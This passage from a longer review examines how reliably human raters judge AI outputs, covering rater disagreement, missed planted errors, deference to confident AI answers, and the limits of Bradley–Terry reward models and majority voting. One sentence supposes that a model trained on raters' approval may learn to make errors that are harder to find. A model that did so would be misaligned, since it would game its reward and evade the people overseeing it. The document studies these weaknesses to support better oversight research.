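Averaging the three psychiatrists' scores raised the lowest ICC only to 0.223. By the standard formula for averaging, it would take about 16 similar raters to reach 0.60, which counts as good under the same convention. That average would measure psychiatric opinion fairly consistently, but Jafari and colleagues object that it may not match any individual psychiatrist's judgement.

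Disagreement tended to be greater where the stakes were higher. Scores deviated by an average of 0.598 points for responses that might support suicidal thoughts, 0.566 for self-harm and 0.461 for ADHD. The average was slightly higher still, at 0.602, for responses that might reinforce hallucinations, although the abstract lists suicide and self-harm as the topics with the most disagreement. The gap between suicide and ADHD was statistically significant but modest, at 0.137 points on a five-point scale.

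Even if the raters agreed on standards, they would still lack feedback. They knew nothing about the user beyond the message and could never learn what happened next. One psychiatrist pointed out that telling someone they are doing fine may feel supportive but delay treatment for years. Another said, "There's no blood test for a good response." A meta-analysis that Jafari and colleagues cite found that even with real patients, clinicians predict suicide risk only marginally better than chance.

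With only three psychiatrists, the study cannot show how common such disagreement is. Each psychiatrist scored each response only once, so the study also cannot show how often they would have given the same response a different score the second time.

### Experts with explicit standards

Experts can agree much more closely when someone settles the standards in advance. In *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale*, Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues (2026) describe a system for evaluating AI answers about the news. They work at Forum AI, a company that builds such evaluations, so they have an interest in showing that the method works. Senior specialists explained how they judged sample answers, and Forum AI turned their reasoning into written rules. Pairs of experts who had not written the rules then applied them independently.

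Goldfarb and colleagues measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha:

α = 1 − D_o / D_e

D_o is the disagreement between ratings of the same item, and D_e is the disagreement to expect if the ratings were shuffled among the items. Perfect agreement gives 1 and chance gives 0. These are the results on items held back for testing:

| Question | α |
|---|---|
| Which of six types of source is this? | 0.83 |
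| Is the answer politically neutral? | 0.72 |
| Is the source state-controlled? | 0.69 |
| Does the answer lean left, right or neither? | 0.65 |

The last result falls just short of Forum AI's own target of 0.67. On the same measure, the psychiatrists' results ranged from −0.20 to 0.21. (Alpha can be negative even if raters do not rank the items in opposite orders. If one always gives a 4 and the other always gives a 2, they disagree on every item, which is more than they would if the scores were shuffled.)

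Written standards do not fully explain the contrast, because the psychiatrists also had detailed standards. Distinguishing a think tank from a newspaper is easier than predicting how a distressed person will react to a message. Forum AI also rewrote rules that experts applied inconsistently, so its method favours questions people can agree on.

Researchers can also increase consistency by removing difficult items. The annotators for *Omni-Reward* (2025) used explicit criteria and reached an alpha of 0.701. The researchers removed 15% of the samples because annotators could not agree on which output was better, and another 23% because the criteria were too vague or too specific.

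Goldfarb and colleagues cite Kahneman and Klein, as well as Shanteau, to support relying on experts. They suggest that healthcare diagnosis, intelligence analysis, legal reasoning and financial risk assessment arguably include important tasks that meet the conditions for expertise.

Intelligence analysts, court judges, stockbrokers and psychiatrists are all on Shanteau's list of poor performers. In *Intuitive Theories of Behavior*, a chapter in a National Research Council book on intelligence analysis, Arkes and Kajdasz (2011) describe a contest between stockbrokers and randomly thrown darts, which they think probably ended because the brokers' lead was embarrassingly small. Tetlock and Mellers (2011), discussing efforts to reform US intelligence agencies after the September 11 attacks, called accountability "more mantra than panacea".

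A narrower version of the claim is plausible, because professionals are often skilled at some tasks and not others. An analyst who cannot forecast a coup may still know which news outlets a government controls. But someone has to test that skill against known facts, not just check whether two analysts agree.

### Why agreement is not accuracy

Suppose two raters check 100 answers. Forty are good, 40 contain an obvious error, and 20 contain an error that neither rater can detect. Both raters approve the same 60 answers and reject the same 40. Their alpha is a perfect 1, but a third of the answers they approved contain an error.

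Disagreement between raters is more informative than agreement because it limits how accurate they can be on average. If two raters give different answers to 30% of a set of yes-or-no questions, one of them is wrong each time, so their average accuracy can't be higher than 85%. Agreement doesn't guarantee any minimum accuracy, because both raters could be wrong about the same questions.

Raters can share a blind spot because the task hides the same thing from all of them, as the flat image did with OpenAI's robot hand. They might also share one because of their working conditions. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that sustained stress could lead many raters to favour responses that offer immediate emotional validation. They have no data showing that this happens, but they work out how much shared conditions could matter. If 1,000 raters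 work in groups of 200, and judgements within each group have a correlation of 0.1, the effective number of independent raters is:

1,000 / (1 + 199 × 0.1) ≈ 48

The smaller effective number makes the average less certain but does not change the size of the bias. If stress pushed raters in the same direction, the bias would remain even if they all judged independently. Checks based on agreement would not detect it, because raters who share a bias still agree.

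Goldfarb and colleagues acknowledge that expert consensus is not objective truth, and that a different panel might have set different standards. They also compared AI judges with and without the experts' rules. Without the rules, the coding agent Claude Code agreed with the experts about which sources were bad hardly more than chance would predict (0.03 on a scale where 1 is perfect), while a version with the rules scored 0.79. The experts' definition of a bad source included anything commercial or informal, which a model could hardly be expected to guess, so the gap may not show that the experts notice things the model misses.

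### Do raters know when they are wrong?

There is limited evidence on whether raters' confidence tracks their accuracy. *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?* (2026) offers an indirect test. People and an AI judge decided which of two stories was more like a third and rated their confidence on a five-point scale. The AI judge chose the highest confidence level in most cases. In those cases, it agreed with 97.0% of the choices people made with the highest confidence, but only 66.7% of those they made with low confidence.

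When the AI judge's confidence was slightly lower, the pattern reversed. Its agreement was moderate with people who had low confidence and no better than chance with people who had high confidence. People's confidence was therefore a useful sign mainly when the judge's confidence was also high. There were fewer cases where the judge's confidence was lower, so the reversal may be a fluke. The test also measured agreement with the AI judge, which could have made the same mistakes as the people.

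When raters say they are unsure, developers often discard the judgement. The *PrivacyAlign* team reviewed judgements that annotators had marked "unsure" and dropped those it confirmed as unsure. In their 2017 experiments, OpenAI and DeepMind excluded pairs that raters said they could not compare. This probably removes some bad labels, but it keeps wrong judgements that raters felt sure about.

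## How many errors do human evaluators miss?

To count the errors an evaluator misses, researchers need to know where the errors are. They usually plant errors in a piece of work, give it to people who don't know the locations, and count how many those people find. The share found has ranged from under a third to more than four fifths, depending mostly on the kind of error.

### Journal reviewers

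*What errors do peer reviewers detect* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2008) analysed a trial involving 607 reviewers for the BMJ, a general medical journal. The researchers inserted nine major and five minor errors of method into each of three published papers about randomised trials. Reviewers had three weeks to return each review and spent just under two hours on it on average, according to *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review*. Reviewers reported an average of 2.58 of the nine major errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third, or about 30%.

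Short training gave reviewers a small, temporary improvement. In *Effects of training on quality of peer review* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2004), one group attended a full-day workshop after reviewing the first paper, and another worked through a self-taught package. On the second paper, the workshop group found 2.96 major errors on average and the self-taught group 3.14, compared with 2.13 for reviewers with no training. About six months later, the advantage was smaller and no longer statistically significant. Most trainees had expected their reviews to improve.

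These counts probably understate what the reviewers noticed. In an earlier BMJ experiment, the editor inserted eight errors into a paper and sent it to 300 reviewers, none of whom spotted more than five. One reviewer later wrote to Times Higher Education that they had listed three fatal flaws and offered to look more closely if anyone wanted a fuller review. Schroter and colleagues acknowledge that some of their reviewers may also have stopped once they had found enough errors to justify rejecting the paper.

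The reviewers' verdicts were better than their lists of errors. Of the untrained group, 76% recommended rejecting the second paper, which was the right decision. A reviewer needs to notice only one serious flaw to reject a paper, so several flaws give several chances. Suppose a reviewer has a 30% chance of noticing each flaw, independently of the others:

| Flaws in the paper | Chance of noticing at least one |
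|---|---|
| 9 | 1 − 0.7⁹ = 96% |
| 3 | 1 − 0.7³ = 66% |
| 1 | 30% |

These figures are only illustrative, because some real flaws are easier to see than others. But they suggest that an evaluator who reliably rejects very bad work may still approve work with a single serious error. As models improve, more of their bad outputs will probably contain just one serious error.

AI reviewers can find a larger share of planted errors, although the comparison is rough because the papers and errors differ. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers, and the best system caught 71. Seven errors were missed by every system, and Litvak had made each of those by deleting information instead of inserting a mistake. Litvak did not measure how often the systems objected to something that was correct.

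### When errors are rare

People also miss a larger share of errors when there are fewer to find. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect and have studied it mainly in visual search, where people look for a target such as a weapon in an X-ray of a bag. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* recounts a 2005 study by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, in which people missed 7% of targets when 50% of the images contained one and 30% when only 1% did.

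*Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites evidence that the effect also occurs in radiologists, airport security officers and drivers looking out for hazards. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a game in which players looked for 78 illegal items. They spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time.

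In this research, a miss is a target the searcher overlooks, and a false alarm is a report of a target that isn't there. When an evaluator is looking for errors, a miss leads them to approve a bad output (a false positive), and a false alarm leads them to reject a good one (a false negative).

Applying Wolfe's two miss rates to 1,000 model outputs gives a rough idea of what happens as a model improves:

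| Bad outputs | Share missed | Bad outputs approved | Bad outputs caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 7% | 35 | 465 |
| 10 | 30% | 3 | 7 |

Fewer bad outputs get past the evaluator in total, so users are still better off with the better model. However, the evaluator now catches 70% of the remaining errors instead of 93%, so the reward signal discourages them less consistently. These exact rates probably won't carry over to text. Comparing two answers is also a different task from searching an image for one target.

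*Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) studied the effect in labelling work similar to preparing training data. In one experiment, students classified images of white blood cells as cancerous or not. When 10% of the cells were cancerous, the students missed 51.1% of the cancerous cells on average, even though the experimenters had told them the proportion.

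Taking a majority vote among seven students made the miss rate higher. A simple case with three voters shows why. If each voter is right with probability *p*, independently of the others, the majority is right with probability:

p³ + 3p²(1 − p)

If three voters judge independently and each has a probability *p* of being right, their majority is more likely to be right than a single voter when *p* is above 0.5, but less likely when *p* is below 0.5. For example, if each voter has a 40% chance of recognising a cancerous cell, the majority has only a 35% chance.

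Epping and colleagues then ran a field experiment with 290 people on DiagnosUs, a platform for labelling medical images. A third of the images were gold items, for which people saw the correct answer after responding. The rest needed labels, and 20% of them showed cancerous cells. When 20% of the gold items were also cancerous, people missed roughly 35 to 40% of the cancerous cells in the images that needed labels. When half of the gold items were cancerous, they missed fewer but raised more false alarms.

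That trade-off makes the result harder to interpret, because people who start to report more targets will miss fewer of them even if they see no better than before. The same trade-off appeared when Wolfe and colleagues tried seven ways to reduce misses, including slower responses and searching in pairs. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, the only one that increased detection was short bursts in which targets were common and people received feedback, and it also increased false alarms.

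The bias carried over to models trained on the labels. When 20% of the gold items were cancerous, the combined yes-or-no labels missed 28% of cancerous cells, and image classifiers trained on those labels missed 24%.

### Checking the work of AI systems

Rarity cannot explain the errors that crowdworkers missed in *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025), because more than half of the scored items contained an error. The researchers showed 2,784 workers tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports, each with a figure that an AI had supposedly extracted from it. Workers had to decide whether the figure was correct, and spent about a minute on each table. In fact the researchers had written the figures themselves, with errors modelled on those that language models had made in earlier work.

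| Planted error | Share caught |
|---|---|
| A wrong digit | 82% |
| A figure from the wrong year or the wrong category of emissions | about 77% |
| A figure that breaks the rules for what counts | 31% |

Workers could catch the first two kinds of error by comparing the figure with the table, but to catch the third they had to understand the rules, which appeared at the bottom of every screen. The 31% result apparently rests on a single table, so it is not a precise estimate for errors of that kind. But workers also did badly on a table where the AI's figure was correct for a technical reason, which only 21% judged correctly.

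Experts also miss errors they could have checked. In *EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026), 12 people with teaching experience scored 12 teaching videos and then saw an AI judge's scores for the same videos. The researchers had changed some of the AI's scores by at least two points on a five-point scale. The analysis covered 26 of these planted errors, all of which the experts could verify from the video alone.

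The experts were told that the AI assistant could be wrong, and they rated how much they agreed with each of its scores. A low enough rating can be counted as an objection. With the cut-off set so that the experts objected to 10% of the sound scores, they caught 44% of the planted errors, including 29% of the smallest errors, 41% of the medium-sized ones and 55% of the largest.

In programming, whether people notice an error depends a lot on whether it causes a visible failure. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people Python tasks to complete with a coding agent. The agent produced correct code, code with a defect that made the checks fail, or code with a defect that the checks did not catch. Participants readily identified the visible failures but often missed the silent defects, while remaining highly confident. Some ran only generic checks that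 could not have exposed the defect, and others misread evidence of it.

Dissanayake and colleagues' interviews with 12 regular users of AI suggest how such habits form. One person checked a system's work at first but stopped once it seemed to be doing a good job. Another said they paid little attention to a coding agent's steps unless something went wrong. When a system rarely fails visibly, users have little reason to look for failures they cannot see.

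### Lack of knowledge, time or attention

GPQA, a set of multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, showed that a lack of knowledge can limit evaluators. David Rein and colleagues published it in 2023, partly for research on scalable oversight. Skilled people from other fields answered 34% of the questions correctly, even though they spent more than half an hour on each question on average and could search the web freely. Guessing would give 25%, and experts in the relevant field answered 65% correctly.

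Those non-experts had plenty of time and good reason to try, so the gap of 31 percentage points mostly reflects their lack of expertise. However, question writers earned bonuses for questions that non-experts got wrong, which makes GPQA harder for outsiders than ordinary scientific questions. Participants also had to answer the questions themselves, and finding mistakes in somebody else's solution may be easier.

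Beck and colleagues' results also help separate lack of knowledge from lack of effort. The same workers, in the same session and for the same pay, caught most of the wrong digits but few of the rule violations. Carelessness would presumably have lowered both detection rates. Half of the workers were also competing for a bonus, which made no meaningful difference to their accuracy. The bonus was small and went only to the top 10%, but this result would be expected if workers were already trying and could not recognize the errors they missed.

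The evidence is less clear on whether spending more time helps. In Beck and colleagues' data, workers' total time barely correlated with their accuracy, but slower workers were more accurate after adjustment for age, attitudes to AI and other factors. Neither result shows whether giving raters more time would make them more accurate, because people who choose to work slowly may differ in other ways. The BMJ reviewers had three weeks but chose to spend about two hours, and they missed most of the errors. The trial did not separate errors missed through lack of knowledge from those missed through lack of patience.

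Visual search experiments come closer to isolating the effects of haste and attention, because anyone can recognise the target once they look at it properly. *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search* (Fleck and Mitroff, 2007) let people correct their previous response, and they caught many of the rare targets they had just missed. Fleck and Mitroff concluded that people get used to answering "no" and respond too quickly. This is hard to reconcile with Wolfe's finding that forcing people to slow down did not help, unless people need a chance to reconsider more than they need extra time.

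Another explanation, from Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, is that people miss most rare targets because their attention drifts. The study tracked how often this happened to 60 people as they searched for targets that appeared in 10% or 50% of trials. If the explanation is right, shorter sessions might help raters more than longer deadlines. Neither would help raters catch errors like those in GPQA, which even a fully attentive person may not recognise.

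### Confident tone, length and a plausible answer

Seeing an AI's answer first can sway a competent evaluator towards it, which makes errors in the answer harder to catch. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms, each with a suggested rating that they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

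| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The comparison is between right and wrong suggestions, so some of the gap comes from right suggestions preventing errors people would otherwise have made. A simulated diagnostic study of 223 health professionals included a baseline. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that wrong AI advice lowered their accuracy significantly below that baseline. It also reports that people defer to AI more as its output becomes harder to check.

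*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) found a similar pattern on 122 questions where a model had low confidence. Seeing the model's two leading answers made people much more accurate when the model was right, but didn't meaningfully improve their accuracy on the 76 questions it got wrong. On those, people adopted a wrong answer from the model more than half the time.

A person can be misled by an output and still give it a low rating. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, physicians who saw a misleading diagnosis from a model often failed to improve on their first answer, and some did worse. Showing them the model's reasoning did not reduce the harm. Yet they tended to rate the misleading responses as neutral or poor. Training uses these ratings rather than the physicians' own diagnoses, so the reward signal may reflect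 a flaw even when the person cannot supply the right answer. The estimates were very imprecise, though.

Few of these experiments varied the style of an answer while keeping its content the same. *Augmentation or erosion?* says people plausibly defer more to fluent, assured language, but notes that none of the clinical studies it identified tested this directly. There is some direct evidence outside medicine. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023), Tom Hosking, Phil Blunsom and Max Bartolo had models write more and less assertive answers, and annotators were less likely to identify factual errors in the more assertive ones.

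Length could hide errors even if it doesn't affect trust, because raters have less time to check each claim. A rater with three minutes has 36 seconds per claim if an answer makes five factual claims, but only nine seconds if it makes 20. The planted-error studies do not measure how much this reduces detection. A longer answer may also contain more errors, which gives the rater more chances to notice one.

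In all of these experiments, either researchers planted the errors or models made them in the ordinary course of a task. A model trained on raters' approval may learn to make errors that are harder to find.

### Easier cases

Evaluators do well when they have something definite to compare the output with. The emissions table helped them spot wrong digits, and failed checks helped the programmers in Dissanayake and colleagues' study notice errors. Similarly, one interviewee said that an AI's citation of a nonexistent article prompted them to start verifying its claims again.

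Expertise can also make up for the lack of a visible signal. *QEDBENCH* (2026) compared human experts with AI judges on university-level proofs. The experts penalised circular reasoning and missing assumptions, whereas the AI judges often noticed a fatal flaw but still gave generous marks. One proof about graphs never stated that the graph had to be connected. The human expert gave it half marks, while the AI judges did not penalise the omission appropriately. Mathematicians have an explicit standard for a valid proof, and everything they need to apply it is on the page. But the AI judges were assessed against the human marks, so the comparison does not measure how many flaws the experts missed.

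A trial of AMIE, Google's medical AI system, has the same limitation. General cardiologists who used it reported clinically significant fabrications in 6.5% of its responses, such as a feature that was not in the heart scan results. *A large language model for complex cardiology care* concludes that doctors who oversee the system identify most of its fabrications. They could compare its statements with the patient's records, which probably helped. But nobody had planted the errors, so the 6.5% excludes any fabrications that the cardiologists overlooked.

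## How much does a rating reveal about quality?

A single comparison shows only which output one rater preferred on one occasion, and the same rater may choose differently the next time. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people judged pairs of AI answers, then judged the same pairs again three days later without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer both times in 68% of 75 comparisons. Ignoring ties, we would expect this result if each rater had an 80% chance of picking their usual favourite each time (0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68).

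Developers collect many comparisons from raters and use the Bradley–Terry model to turn them into scores. How much those scores reveal about quality depends on why the raters chose as they did.

### From votes to scores

If raters prefer A to B 75% of the time, the odds in favor of A are 3 to 1. The Bradley–Terry model estimates the difference in reward as the natural logarithm of those odds, which is about 1.1.

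| Share preferring A | Odds | Difference in reward |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 to 1 | 0 |
| 75% | 3 to 1 | 1.1 |
| 90% | 9 to 1 | 2.2 |
| 99% | 99 to 1 | 4.6 |

The model's predictions depend only on the differences between scores, so adding 10 to every score would not change them. Because these differences add, the odds multiply. If 75% of raters prefer A to B and 75% prefer B to C, the model predicts odds of 9 to 1 for A over C, or 90%. This lets a developer score a large set of outputs without comparing every pair, as long as raters' choices follow the model.

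In Xing's formula, log-odds = η + β × Δ, the difference in reward reflects the true difference in quality (Δ), how well raters can perceive that difference (β), and any bias unrelated to quality (η). The difference in reward is usually interpreted as a measure of the difference in quality alone. The formula draws on an economic theory called rational inattention, in which people look more closely only while the benefit outweighs the effort. In that theory, β is the inverse of the effort needed to find a difference, so a difference that takes twice as much effort to find has half the β. Xing treats the formula as a simplified description and derives it exactly only in a special case.

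*Whose Gold?* (2026) provides a clear example of η. It gave an AI judge the same 500 items twice, changing only the format in which the judge had to answer. The judge's two verdicts matched on 47.2% of the items. It switched from A to B on 146 items and from B to A on 3.

### Close or hidden?

An even split may mean that two outputs are equally good, or that β is too low for raters to see the difference. Suppose raters compare two summaries of a long contract. They may split 50–50 because both summaries are accurate, or because one invents a clause and nobody has checked it against the contract. The summaries get equal scores either way, which is harmless if both are accurate, but if one invents a clause, the reward signal does not discourage doing so.

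*When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025) found something similar in ratings of supportive conversations. In 48% of the conversations where the median expert rated a reply as dismissive, at least one crowd worker thought it validated the other person's emotions or showed understanding. No two experts disagreed in that way. Someone who saw only the crowd's ratings might conclude that these replies were debatable, though experts found them plainly poor. However, one dissenting crowd worker is not an even split, and people rated single replies rather than choosing between two.

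The same ambiguity arises when AI models test one another. *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (2026) considered a scoring system in which models write questions, answer them and criticise the answers. If an answer survives criticism, the question may have been easy, or the critic may have missed an error. The two explanations would change the question-writer's and the critic's scores in opposite directions. The researchers could not tell from the results which explanation was correct, so they abandoned the system.

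### How many ratings does it take?

In the ordinary Bradley–Terry model, a vote is most informative about the difference in quality when raters are close to evenly split. Xing shows that this holds only in proportion to β². If *q* is the probability of choosing A, the information that one vote carries about Δ is:

information = β² × q × (1 − q)

This is Fisher information, which measures how precisely one can estimate an unknown number from data. The term q × (1 − q) is never more than a quarter, which it reaches when a contest is evenly split. If β falls to a tenth of its value, a vote in such a contest carries a hundredth as much information.

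The square comes from noise in the votes. When the split is close to even, the share choosing the better output exceeds 50% by roughly βΔ/4, so halving β halves the lead. Random scatter in that share shrinks only with the square root of the number of votes, so detecting a lead half the size takes four times as many votes.

Xing also works out a minimum number of votes. Suppose a developer knows that one output is better by an amount δ and wants to find out which, with at most a probability α of getting it wrong. There is no bias, and the votes are independent. One vote is distributed slightly differently depending on which output is better, and a standard measure of that difference, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is at most (βδ)²/2. The divergences of independent votes add up, and an error rate of α requires a total of at least 2(1 − 2α)². Dividing the second figure by the first gives:

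n ≥ 4(1 − 2α)² / (β²δ²)

With α = 0.05 and δ = 1, the numerator is 3.24. The last column below gives how many votes a simple majority needs to reach the same error rate.

| β | Chance that one vote is right | Minimum for any method | Needed for a simple majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 4 | 11 |
| 0.1 | 52.5% | 324 | about 1,080 |
| 0 | 50% | no number is enough | no number is enough |

This is only a lower bound, so 4 or 324 votes may not be enough. At β = 0, the votes are distributed the same way whichever output is better, so no analysis of them can identify the better output more reliably than guessing. A similar limit applies to recovering a whole set of rewards, even if the developer uses earlier answers to choose which pairs to ask about next.

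This gives a rough way to compare spending on more raters with spending on better conditions for them. If extra time or a better view of the output raised β from 0.1 to 0.2, the minimum number of votes would fall from 324 to 81. That would save money even if each vote cost three times as much.

### Every majority right, and the ranking wrong

Collecting more votes at least establishes which output the majority prefers. But a reward model has to combine many of these majority preferences into one set of scores, and Xing shows that the scores can rank outputs in the wrong order even if every majority is right.

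Suppose three outputs have true qualities A = 2, B = 1 and C = 0. Raters have no bias, but C's faults are obvious when they compare it with B and hard to notice when they compare it with A, perhaps because A and C are written in the same style. The table uses one version of Xing's example, with an equal number of votes on each pair.

| Pair | True difference | β | Raters choosing the better output | Prediction of the fitted model |
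|---|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | 1 | 0.4 | 60% | 47% |
| A against C | 2 | 0.2 | 60% | 73% |
| B against C | 1 | 2 | 88% | 75% |

The best-fitting scores are about 0.98 for A, 1.11 for B and 0 for C. The model therefore ranks B first, even though A is the best output and most raters preferred A to B.

No set of scores can fit these votes exactly. The log-odds are 0.4 for A over B and 2 for B over C, so an exact fit would require 2.4 for A over C, but the actual figure is 0.4. In general, an exact fit requires the log-odds to add up to zero around every loop of comparisons, such as A over B, B over C and C over A. When every pair gets the same number of votes, the fitted scores rank outputs by their overall win rate. B wins 40% of its votes against A and 88% against C, an average of 64%, while A wins 60% against each, so B ranks above A even though A wins most of the votes between them.

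When raters have different tastes, a Bradley–Terry model ranks outputs by their average wins, which is known as the Borda rule, even if it is fitted to unlimited data. This ranking may not match how much people value the outputs on average, a problem Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026) discuss in *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*.

A perfect fit does not guarantee the right ranking either. If β is the same for every pair and raters add a fixed bonus for a trait such as a confident tone, the votes still pass the loop test. The fitted score is the bonus plus β times the quality. With β = 0.5, an output of quality 2 and no bonus scores 1, while a confident output of quality 1 with a bonus of 1 scores 1.5 and ranks higher.

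### Why the same votes fit different explanations

It might seem that a better model could estimate β and η along with quality and correct for them. Passive labels, meaning votes collected without measuring or changing how raters reached them, do not contain enough information for this. A vote depends on quality, attention and bias only through the sum η + βΔ, and many combinations give the same sum. For example, all of these predict that 55% of raters will choose A:

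| η | β | Δ | What is going on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.2 | A is slightly better, and raters see this clearly |
| 0 | 0.1 | 2 | A is much better, and raters barely notice |
| 0.4 | 0.1 | −2 | A is much worse, but raters like its style |

Xing proves more generally that any quality scores can explain any set of votes if the biases can take any value. If there are no biases but β can vary from pair to pair, the scores only need to agree with the majority on each pair. These explanations would still fit equally well with a larger reward model or more votes of the same kind.

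Breaking the tie requires an extra assumption or measurement. *Aggregate-then-Calibrate for Human-centered Assessment with Theoretical Guarantees* (2026) compares the standard model with CrowdBT, which assumes that each rater has their own level of reliability and gives less weight to raters whose choices are close to random. This helps if only some raters are careless, but not if a flaw is hidden from everyone, because then there is no reliable rater to give more weight to.

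Developers can also change β deliberately, for example by pointing raters to page 40 of the contract. If raters who were evenly split on the contract summaries then start to favor one, the difference had been hidden from them. If they stay evenly split, the summaries may really be close in quality, or the hint may not have pointed to the flaw.

### Votes on Chatbot Arena

Xing looked for signs of these effects in votes from Chatbot Arena, where members of the public compare answers from two AI models. The site's leaderboard comes from a Bradley–Terry fit to these votes. After dropping ties and pairs of models with fewer than 100 decisive votes, Xing had 15,001 votes on 74 pairs drawn from 32 models.

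Xing tested whether the log-odds summed to zero around loops of models, as they must if each model has a single score. Xing split the log-odds into a part that scores could explain and a leftover, cyclic part, which made up 4.2% of the total. Noisy votes produce some cyclic part even when each model has a single score, so Xing simulated 2,000 sets of votes from the best-fitting scores. The cyclic part averaged 2.5% in the simulations, and fewer than one in a hundred had as much as the real votes.

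So the single-score model is slightly wrong for these votes. The best scores lose only about 0.003 bits per comparison, part of which is sampling noise. The result also depends on how ties are treated, which were 31% of the original data. When Xing counted a tie as half a win for each side, the excess was no longer statistically significant at the 5% level.

The misfit also doesn't show that raters overlooked anything. Different people voted on different questions, and pooling their votes could produce loops even if everyone paid full attention. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (2026) suggests another cause, that voters compare closely related models differently from unrelated ones, but notes that Arena data cannot distinguish this from differences in taste between voters.

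### An experiment with a known right answer

To measure β directly, researchers need comparisons where they know the true difference. Xing used such comparisons from *The Attentional Drift Diffusion Model of Simple Perceptual Decision-Making* (Tavares, Perona and Rangel, 2017). Twenty-five people memorised the angle of a target line, then repeatedly saw two lines and chose the one closer to that angle. They had no time limit, got no feedback on these choices, and earned a dollar for each correct answer in a random sample. An eye-tracker recorded where they looked.

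Xing analysed 31,854 of the comparisons. The lines differed by zero to three steps of 5 degrees, and β per step varied sixfold between people, from 0.45 to 2.70. With a difference of one step, the least sensitive person would choose correctly about 61% of the time and the most sensitive about 94%. This spread could come from differences in eyesight, memory or effort, because β combines them. If different raters judge different pairs, a spread like this could also produce the uneven β that caused the fitted model's error in the three-output example.

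The choices revealed which line was closer to the target but almost nothing about how much closer. Each choice carried 0.33 bits of information about the direction of the difference and 0.0001 bits about its size. The time people took to choose carried 0.035 bits about the size. People took an average of 2.2 seconds when the lines were equally close to the target and 1.4 seconds when the difference was greatest. Xing therefore suggests that developers record response times.

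People also showed a bias of the kind that η represents. Looking at one line for a second longer than the other was associated with a 0.91 increase in the log-odds of choosing it, almost as much as a one-step advantage in accuracy. People may look longer at whatever they are already about to choose, so this alone does not show that looking affects choice. But in a second experiment, with 20 people, Tavares and colleagues steered people's gaze by showing one line first and ending the viewing only after people had looked at it for at least 0.8 seconds and at the other for at least 0.2. When the lines were equally good, this made people more likely to choose the line with the 0.8-second minimum.

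### Can response times reveal hidden differences?

The evidence from ratings of AI text is less encouraging. In *ResponseRank*, Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025) trained reward models on comparisons by 227 crowd workers and tested several possible signs of how strong each preference was. Response time was not useful, though the workers also had to fill in reasons and other ratings, which may have obscured any pattern. Agreement among the four people who judged each pair worked better, and raised the reward model's score on a separate benchmark by 3 percentage points. However, agreement only summarizes the votes, so an even split doesn't show whether the outputs are close in quality or differ in a way the raters couldn't see.

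Echenique and colleagues prove that response times and choices together can reveal the average strength of preference in a mixed group, which choices alone cannot, even if each person judges only one pair. The proof assumes that raters gather evidence until it reaches a threshold, so a strong preference leads to a quick choice, and that all raters share the same threshold. The method worked on simulated data and in an experiment on choices between payments at different times.

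Response times presumably reflect how strong a preference raters feel. A rater who never notices an invented clause in a summary has no evidence to gather about it, and may take as long as they would to choose between two equally good summaries. In Tavares and colleagues' experiment, the lines were in plain view, so slow choices meant that the lines were closely matched. Nobody seems to have shown that response times can distinguish a pair of texts that are similar in quality from a pair with a difference the rater missed.

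### When averaging helps and when it does not

Hiring more raters is the obvious remedy for unreliable ones. The eighteenth-century French mathematician Condorcet gave the original argument for this in his jury theorem. He showed that if each voter is right more often than not and their errors are independent, a majority vote becomes more accurate as the group grows, and approaches certainty.

A hidden flaw can break the first condition. Suppose each of five raters has a 30% chance of spotting it, independently of the others. At least three of them will spot it only 16% of the time:

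10 × 0.3³ × 0.7² + 5 × 0.3⁴ × 0.7 + 0.3⁵ ≈ 0.16

With 25 raters, a majority spots the flaw less than 2% of the time.

A majority vote discards information contained in the raters' individual votes. If the developer instead rejected an output whenever any of the five raters objected, it would catch 83% of flawed outputs, but it would also reject more good ones. If each rater wrongly objects to 10% of good outputs, this rule rejects 41% of them, whereas a majority vote rejects less than 1%.

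When raters compare a flawed output with a sound one, the result depends on what they do if they miss the flaw. If they guess, each has a 65% chance of choosing the sound output (30% from spotting the flaw, plus half of the remaining 70%), and a majority of five chooses it 76% of the time. But if the flawed output is more polished and everyone who misses the flaw prefers it, each rater has only a 30% chance of choosing the sound output, and a majority of five chooses it just 16% of the time.

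Breaking the second condition, independence, puts a floor under the error that averaging can remove. If *n* raters are equally accurate and the correlation between any two raters' errors is ρ, the variance of their average error is:

variance for one rater × (ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

Adding raters reduces the error specific to each rater but not the error they share. If the errors of any two raters have correlation ρ, then n raters are equivalent to n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent raters, which can never exceed 1/ρ. With a correlation of 0.2, a thousand raters are equivalent to fewer than five independent ones.

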